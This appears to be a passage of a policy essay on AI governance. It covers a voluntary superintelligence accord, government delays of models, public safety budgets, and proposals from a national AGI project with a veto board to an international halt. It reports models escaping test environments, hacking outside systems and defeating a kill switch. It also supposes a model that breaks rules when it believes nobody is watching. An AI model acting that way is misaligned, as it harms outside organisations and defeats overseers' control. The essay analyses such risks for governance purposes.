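Loss of control appears much more clearly in an agreement that binds nobody. Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, together with the heads or senior executives of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. Before the signing, models had broken into outside computer systems during testing in a series of incidents. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of checks:

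- Developers monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and make sure that the models do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them and sees that the problems are fixed.

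These checks start during training, so they could catch a dangerous system much earlier than a review shortly before release would. An outside auditor who reports to the board is also harder for a project manager to ignore than a safety team that reports to that manager.

TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact* (2026) found no mention of consequences for a company that breaks the agreement. Companies apparently choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings. The agreement also sets no limit on speed, as Gan observed, so a company could pay for all four layers and still train its next model as fast as before.

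Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing". The accord's text leaves open the possibility of later laws. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

In June, officials forced the withdrawal of a model within days of its release because they thought foreigners might use it to find software flaws. The president responded less forcefully when models broke into other systems on their own, asking the companies to police themselves.

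### Refusing to work with China

Governments can also make caution less risky by agreeing with their rivals to wait. In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety, even though a summit with President Xi Jinping had made progress, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). TechSpot had reported a proposal under which the two countries might warn each other about dangerous AI incidents.

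Exchanging warnings would cost little money and need not reveal how to build a better model. It would not stop either country from racing, but it could make each a little more confident that the other took the danger seriously. In the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman describe, whether a government holds back depends on that confidence. A president who refuses even this step may be unlikely to agree to a joint pause, which would require far more trust.

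Trump may have doubted that China would report its incidents honestly, and a public refusal can precede a quieter agreement. Even so, his decision is evidence that a national project would not automatically agree with its rival to slow down.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Defense Department both buys AI and guards against its misuse. Since its February dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use, the administration has been fighting in federal court to designate the company a "supply-chain risk", according to the Center for American Progress.

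Anthropic accepted losing a customer to keep its limits. OpenAI took the work, so Anthropic's restraint did not keep AI off classified networks. But the pressure to drop the limits came from the government. In a national project, no company could refuse the armed forces, so they would not need to find another supplier.

The department might still insist on thorough testing of any system it bought, because military customers have good reason to want a weapon that obeys orders. But they have less reason to accept restrictions that would leave a working system idle, as the long delay in fitting safer devices to nuclear weapons showed.

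### What the public money buys

The Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, is the nearest thing the United States has to a national AI project. The department is connecting the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that researchers can use AI to design experiments and analyse the results. The safeguards in the founding order deal mainly with classification, supply chains and cybersecurity.

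Governments have budgeted little for testing AI compared with what they spend on using it. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, in the 2024 fiscal year. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded four AI companies contracts worth up to $200 million each, 20 times the institute's maximum for fiscal 2024. Britain promised more, an initial £100 million in 2023, for the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute.

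These sums don't reliably show what share of public AI spending goes to safety, because the NSA now does much of the American testing and its budget is secret. Military programmes also rarely separate the cost of making a system safe from the cost of making it useful. Anthropic promised in June to supply "a significant compute allocation" for official testing and research, which is a clearer sign of how little the government spends. The government needs computing power from a company it examines, so it is not yet paying the full cost of oversight.

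### What companies have accepted

OpenAI has accepted a delay for reasons closer to loss of control. TechSpot reported that the company paused the training of its most powerful models in September after a model escaped containment and its kill switch failed.

| Decision in 2026 | What had to wait | How long | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Customers' access | 19 days | Misuse and foreign access |
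| Government limit on GPT-5.6 | General release | 12 days until approval | Misuse and foreign access |
| Government request on cryptography | One field of research | Since October or November, by some reports | Theft and broken encryption |
| OpenAI's pause after a model escaped containment | Training of its most powerful models | From September | Loss of control |

OpenAI stopped training while Anthropic and Google were competing for the same customers, which is some evidence against the claim that companies in a race cannot wait. But OpenAI had a commercial reason for some of its caution, since an escaped model can expose its developer to lawsuits and bad publicity. It also stopped after something had already gone wrong. A year-long pause over a danger that had not yet appeared would be a much harder test of whether a company can wait.

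Companies have made other sacrifices for safety too. In the month before Fable 5's release, Anthropic moved staff from other teams to double the number of people working on its safeguards. It also set its classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, knowing that this would annoy customers. OpenAI used more than 700,000 hours of processor time, equal to about 80 processors running for a year, on automated attempts to break GPT-5.6's safeguards. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that would cost about $1.4 million, a small expense for a company that Basu reports was seeking at least $30 billion in new funding.

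Most of that work, unlike the pause in training, was again aimed at misuse. Sam Altman also said that OpenAI would delay going public until it could "make confident safety decisions". But Basu cites a *New York Times* report that the company's executives had dismissed internal warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems.

Anthropic's precautions also have serious gaps. According to Mascellino, the company has reported four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organizations' systems without permission. The staff Anthropic moved before Fable 5's release were working on what customers might do with a model, but these failures happened during the company's own tests.

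### Europe, Britain and China

The European Union has written more safety obligations into law. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", and the Act's code of practice, published in July 2025, lists loss of control as one of them. Companies that break the rules risk fines of up to 3 percent of their worldwide turnover.

Most of the developers that these rules affect are American, so European governments give up little by imposing them. They have been less firm when the costs fell on European businesses. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the act's rules for high-risk uses of AI by up to 16 months. European businesses were complaining about the burden at the time, and technical standards were still unfinished.

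Britain's spending on AI safety has mostly gone to research and testing. Its AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the release. The institute's findings can inform a decision to delay a model, but it has no power to order a delay or keep a model off the market.

China has imposed longer waits, but to control what chatbots tell citizens. Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but did not open it to the general public until the end of August, after regulators had approved it. Rules that took effect that month require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values". The Chinese government held up a leading company for months while American competitors were already selling their products, which suggests that a government in a race will still accept delays for the kind of safety it values most.

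### One administration's record

The American cases cover about six months under one president, whose policy changed quickly. Trump had repealed his predecessor's AI order and opposed new rules, but his administration came close to licensing because of a single model with alarming hacking skills. A convincing demonstration that a model could escape control might change policy just as fast. The September incidents have come closest to such a demonstration so far, and they led to the accord.

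According to another analysis in Just Security, the president could not have created a compulsory licence without authority from Congress, and courts would quickly have blocked an attempt. The administration may therefore have held back partly because its legal powers were weak. Bills now before Congress would strengthen them. A government that owned an AGI project would not need a licensing law to delay its own model.

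The government's role is the hardest thing to generalize. In June it acted as a gatekeeper and lost little from delay, while in the Pentagon dispute it was a customer that wanted fewer restrictions. The leaders of a national AGI project would be both gatekeeper and customer, with a rival to beat and their own reputations at stake. No government has yet had to choose publicly between waiting and using a powerful AI system of its own.

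## What would make a developer pay, and does it have to be a public project?

Congress could write a duty to wait into the law creating a national AGI project, instead of relying on the project leaders' patience. Hastings-Woodhouse has drawn up a plan for this, based partly on interviews with experts in AI safety and governance. Most of the plan would also work for private companies, so it helps to show what public ownership would add.

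### A board with the power to refuse

Hastings-Woodhouse says the project should have four priorities but describes only three. She wants its leaders to keep measuring how hard alignment is, stay willing to stop racing to AGI, and plan from the start for what they will do once they have it. She agrees that the United States should stop authoritarian states from using AI to dominate the world, but wants the leaders to accept that racing may not achieve this.

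She then recommends seven safety features:

- Technical teams report test results at regular intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities.
- Any member of the technical staff can stop a training run in an emergency.
- A civilian board of technical experts approves or refuses large training runs and the internal use of new models.
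- Auditors check whether the safety measures work, while a separate team estimates the risk of catastrophe.
- An intelligence office tracks rivals' progress and prepares for crises such as the theft of a model.
- A national laboratory develops ways to verify a future treaty on AI.
- The project limits how much authority AI systems have over its research and how far they may speed it up.

The risk team is separate because people who want to go ahead may be tempted to underestimate the danger. The limit on automated research protects oversight, because if AI systems made research 30 times faster, people might need 30 times as many hours to review it.

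### A three-month delay, step by step

Suppose the project is training its largest model when a test for deception gives an ambiguous result. The model breaks its instructions slightly more often when it seems to believe that nobody is watching, but the difference could be chance, and the safety staff want three months to find out.

An engineer asks the duty officer, a senior employee with the power to stop training, to halt the run. Hastings-Woodhouse would keep the duty officer away from the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people. Within an hour or so, the engineer has to justify the halt to the auditors and the risk team. If they find the concern credible, they take it to the board and a senior official in the executive branch a few hours later. A saboteur who convinced no one else could therefore stop the project only briefly.

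The auditors look for flaws in the project's safety methods, including the test. The risk team estimates the danger of continuing. It might put the chance of losing control at 2 percent but be unable to rule out 10 percent. Before training can resume, the technical teams must give the board a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next stage is safe enough. The board can approve it only by a supermajority. If that means four votes out of five, two doubtful members can keep the run stopped for the full three months.

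An ambiguous result therefore keeps the project waiting, because the people who want to continue have to prove their case. At NASA, by contrast, the engineers who wanted to look for damage to *Columbia* had to persuade their managers. The board would have independent authority, like the US Navy's submarine inspectors. It would have much more power than the panel of four physicists that advised the Manhattan Project's Interim Committee on using the bomb, because that panel's recommendations weren't binding.

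Hastings-Woodhouse expects such pauses. Nobody can yet write a complete safety case for a system much more capable than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to delay AGI until researchers made breakthroughs. She thinks the project should accept the delay.

### How political leaders could override the board

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests choosing the board the way the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board is chosen. The president would nominate up to five members, the Senate would confirm them, and no more than three could belong to one party. If restarting the training run took four votes, three members loyal to the president could not do it alone. But a president could look for a fourth who belonged to no party, or try to dismiss members who voted no. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't discuss dismissal. She suggests a special inspector general could do the auditing, but President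 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

Political leaders could also bypass the board, which would rule only on technical safety while they decided how to use the system strategically. They could classify military planning with a half-tested model as a strategic matter, and Hastings-Woodhouse admits that there is no clear line between technical safety and strategy.

They would also influence what the board knew. If the intelligence office reported that China was three months from AGI, board members might accept a risk they would otherwise refuse. Hastings-Woodhouse wants to keep this office separate from the developers so that nobody exaggerates the threat to justify going faster. But she suggests putting it in the Defense Department, which would probably be one of the system's main users.

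If all else failed, Congress could change the law, as it did to let the Tennessee Valley Authority finish the Tellico Dam. Under the plan, the president could order a halt but not a restart. In a crisis, the project's staff might have to decide whether to obey an unlawful order to restart.

The board would still make a difference, because overriding it would take a dismissal, a new law or an open dispute about its powers. In a classified project, though, few people might learn of the dispute.

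According to Hastings-Woodhouse, one advantage of a single project is that it could set one standard for when to pause without having to account for competitors with looser standards. By contrast, Anthropic's safety policy allowed the company to weaken its safeguards if a less careful rival was overtaking it. But a law could also set one standard for several companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission already makes binding decisions about reactors it doesn't own.

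### Binding rules on private companies

Merging the American companies would let them pause until the best Chinese developer caught up. A regulator could gain as much time by pausing them all at once, which would apply Gan's common rule within one country.

Three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced AI were before Congress in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for testing models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

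| Proposal | Who tests | Main power | Limit on speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Independent organizations | Government can block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | No |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Independent organizations | Developers need approval before release | No |
| SAFE AI Act (Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy) | Government staff inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards before internal use or release | Yes |

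The MONITOR Act would put the administration's existing practice into law. Its licences, like the delay to GPT-5.6, would hold up finished models but not the training of new ones. The SAFE AI Act comes much closer to what advocates want from a public project. It would let CAISI, the government's testing body, limit how fast a company's models improve, or how much computing power and other resources the company puts into them. CAISI could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research.

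The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders. This would make companies take into account more of the risk they impose on others, but not the full cost of a disaster that did more damage than the company was worth.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. In Gan's main scenario, racing companies complete the takeoff period in that time. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately. But the secretary serves the president and promotes American business, and so would be at least as open to political pressure as Hastings-Woodhouse's board.

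Advocates of regulation disagree about who should do the testing. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organization that supports the FRONTIER Act, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI. He wants a competitive market of independent verifiers who are accountable for results. Companies might then choose the most lenient verifier, unless the government punished verifiers that missed problems. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent, since there are only about five leading developers. It also warns that a requirement to test models before release would work only as well as CAISI's staff and tools allow.

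In September, a coalition that included Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked the Senate to require independent audits and compliance with standards set by the government. The White House has moved partway towards this by giving developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

Regulation would cost taxpayers much less than building AGI because they would pay mainly for inspectors. Companies and their customers would bear the cost of delay. The most serious weakness of regulation is that American law does not bind Chinese developers. A national project would not bind them either, so this is a reason to want an international agreement rather than public ownership.

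### Paying companies to be safer

A government could leave the companies private and pay for their precautions, as the US government did for DuPont's at Hanford. It could also make computing power cheaper, in the hope that developers would spend some of the savings on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) shows that cheaper computing can make AI either safer or more dangerous.

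In their model, each developer divides its computing power between performance and safety:

p = B × Xₚ^β

s = A × Xₛ^α × p^(−θ)

Xₚ is the computing power used for performance, p, and Xₛ is the computing power used for safety. A and B measure how productive the two kinds of work are, while α and β measure how much each gains from more computing power. The "safety tax", θ, measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as its performance improves. The result, s, is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 3 means odds of three to one, or a 75 percent chance.

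If a price cut leads a developer to use c times as much computing power for both purposes, s changes by a factor of c^(α − θβ). Safety therefore improves only if θ is less than α/β. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is θ = 1, and the developer quadruples its computing power. With θ = 0.5, its chance of avoiding disaster rises from 75 to 81 percent. With θ = 1.5, the chance falls to 68 percent, because the gain in performance adds more risk than the extra safety work removes. In that case, a tax on chips would do more for safety than a subsidy.

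If the safety tax is high, a small subsidy to a single developer makes the race more dangerous. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can put its resources into safety. This supports giving one project overwhelming resources, whether it is public or private. But Jensen and colleagues assume that developers want performance only in order to win. A government that wanted better weapons or earlier cures for their own sake would still have a reason to hurry.

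Subsidizing the more careful of two companies can backfire too. If that company is only slightly more careful than its rival, the rival may respond to the subsidy by cutting precautions, and the overall danger often rises. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can make its rivals more careful, but their project reduces the competitive pressure by going slowly, whereas a subsidy makes the careful company a stronger competitor.

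Jensen and colleagues found these patterns by solving the model on a computer for many sets of values, so the patterns are not proven to hold in general. The model also has only one round, so a developer cannot slow down after seeing what its rival does.

A government could avoid some of these problems by paying only for safety. It might, for example, replace the income a company lost during a three-month delay. The payment would not restore the company's lead, so the government would also have to pay its rivals to wait, and it would need auditors to check that all the companies had stopped. Together, these measures would amount to a common rule for the companies, with compensation for following it.

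### Selling shares to rivals

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who helped develop the race model in *Racing to the Precipice*, wants to make losing the race less frightening. His *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) proposes that one or more private companies build AGI and sell shares worldwide. Foreign governments, including China's, could also buy shares, perhaps up to 20 percent for any one country.

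The company's home government, probably the United States, could still stop development until the company met safety standards. But it would promise not to nationalize the company or impose punitive taxes on it. The company might put some of its data centres abroad, where other governments could seize them if the United States broke its promises.

Foreign shareholders would receive part of the winner's profits, so their governments might be less willing to take risks to win. In the earlier example of a national project facing a hostile state, reducing enmity from 0.9 to 0.5 would raise the safety level from 0.33 to 0.6 with the same lead. A catastrophe would also harm shareholders in ways unrelated to dividends, and Bostrom expects them to press the company to consider more than profit.

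The proposal costs little public money and is close to the present arrangement, which makes it easier to adopt than a new international body like Intelsat for AGI. National regulators would check safety under rules that Bostrom leaves for others to design. He takes no position on whether there should be one company or several. He acknowledges that if there were several, a company that held back a harmful product for the public's sake might lose the sale to a competitor.

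The proposal does least to ease the fear of military defeat. A Chinese state fund with 20 percent of the shares would receive dividends, but it could not stop American forces from using the system. The shares would also hold their value only if the United States kept its promise not to seize them, and the temptation to break that promise would grow as AGI became more powerful.

### A slowdown that each country can check

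The AI Futures Project, whose earlier scenario supplied some of Gan's assumptions, published *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026. In the new scenario, which the group offers as a recommendation, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario, explains how it would work. The two countries would take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace existing ones through sales records and the electricity use of large data centres. They would then move the chips to sites that both countries could audit. The AI Futures Project estimates that they could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. The monitoring equipment would take a year or two to prepare.

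Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models, but only up to a limit that both countries raised at the same time. They would pause in the mid-2030s, when their systems were about as capable as the most brilliant people. Researchers would keep these systems in guarded data centres and use them to study alignment before anyone built superintelligence.

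The plan also requires companies to publish their research methods. A company would gain less from rushing to a discovery that its competitors could soon copy, so publication would weaken the race between companies as well as the one between countries. Outside researchers could look for mistakes that a classified project would hide. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* accepts that publication would greatly reduce AI companies' profits, but expects more companies and countries to have leading models.

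The agreement could not last forever. The countries would have to assume that the missing 1.5 percent of chips were in secret projects. If only the number of chips mattered, a secret project would need about 11 years to do what all the world's chips could do in two months. Better algorithms would shorten that time, and eventually people might be able to train dangerous systems on ordinary equipment. Alexander also notes that arms control agreements often collapse. The plan therefore aims to go as fast as it safely can, instead of waiting indefinitely.

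*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains how to detect a dangerous project but not who decides what counts as dangerous. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes a breakthrough in 2031 that American regulators want to ban. The two presidents argue and threaten each other until China gives in. Each country could cripple the other's computing power if the agreement broke down, so both would want a clearer procedure before signing. A defender of the plan replied that even a loose agreement would be better than the present race, and invited critics to suggest something more specific.

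Surveillance is also a concern in the same critique. By the end of the plan, only about 0.1 percent of chip-equivalents (100 million of about 100 billion) would run under even a partial promise not to keep users' data. The plan's defender said it could work with much more privacy.

Séb Krier, who used to work for the British government, thinks the plan would give states too much power over research. Its defenders answer that it does not nationalize any company, and that the American president can already use the Defense Production Act and export controls against AI companies.

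Reaching a bargain may be harder than building the technology. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the terms most attractive to China, such as access to American algorithms and time to catch up, are the ones Washington is least likely to accept. China would see an agreement that preserved the American lead as enforced inferiority. Trump's refusal in October to work with China on AI safety supports Friedman's doubts, though a serious accident could change both governments' minds.

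### Stopping before AGI

Researchers at MIRI want governments to stop much earlier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. It would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²². DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so the ban would prevent anyone from training a new model on that scale. People could keep using existing models that were safe.

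The agreement would also ban some research into better algorithms, because they could undermine the computing limit. Inspectors would monitor chips, interview researchers and rely on whistleblowers, while each country's intelligence agencies looked for secret projects. Members could impose sanctions on countries that refused to join and, if necessary, disrupt their attempts to build superintelligence.

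A worldwide halt removes the reason to hurry more completely than the other proposals, because no developer may continue. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

They admit that the halt would sacrifice useful AI, give up the American lead, hurt industry and financial markets, and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They also admit governments do not yet have the political will for it. They think the halt is worth these harms and risks because nobody knows how to align superintelligence, and even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable.

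A halt could also stop researchers from studying the systems they most need to understand. Plan A's supporters hope that AI systems as capable as the best human scientists will help solve alignment, whereas MIRI's researchers want to stop before AI can automate AI research. If alignment research makes good progress with weaker models, the halt gives researchers more time at less risk. If it doesn't, the world could wait for decades, learn little and face the same danger when the agreement ends.

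Verification may be more practical for data centres than for everything that uses AI. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) describes workable methods for checking international agreements but expects serious political resistance to detailed inspection of weapons and other mobile devices. Research now could make future inspections cheaper and less likely to expose secrets, so Hastings-Woodhouse wants even a national AGI project to pay for a verification laboratory. Its staff could work with foreign scientists, as American and Soviet scientists did in 1988 when they tested ways to monitor nuclear explosions.

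### What public ownership would add

| Arrangement | What reduces the hurry | Who checks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project with an independent board | No domestic rivals | The board, auditors and risk team | Public money and concentrated power |
| Speed limit for private companies | Domestic rivals slow down together | Government staff or independent verifiers | Delayed products and income |
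| Very large subsidy to one developer | Rivals can no longer compete | The government that pays | Public money |
| Open Global Investment | Rivals share the winner's profits | National regulators | Profits shared with foreign investors |
| Plan A | The United States and China raise one limit together | Auditors from both countries and the public | Company profits, privacy and the American lead |
| International halt | Nobody may continue | Inspectors and intelligence agencies | The benefits of more capable AI |

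Public ownership would give a government faster control than regulation would. A president could stop a national project with one order, while a company might challenge a similar order in court or hide a problem from inspectors. If AI improved as quickly as Aschenbrenner expects, regulators might not have time to write a rule, let alone wait 18 months for it to take effect. The government also wouldn't have to compensate shareholders for lost income.

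Officials with direct control of the project could restart it as easily as they could stop it, unless the board could resist them. They would want to use the system themselves, and they would appoint the people who decided whether it was safe.

Congress can create a strong safety authority before it decides on ownership. It could give a board like Hastings-Woodhouse's power over private companies now. If the government later merged those companies into one project, the board could keep its powers, and the project's leaders would not have chosen its members or procedures.
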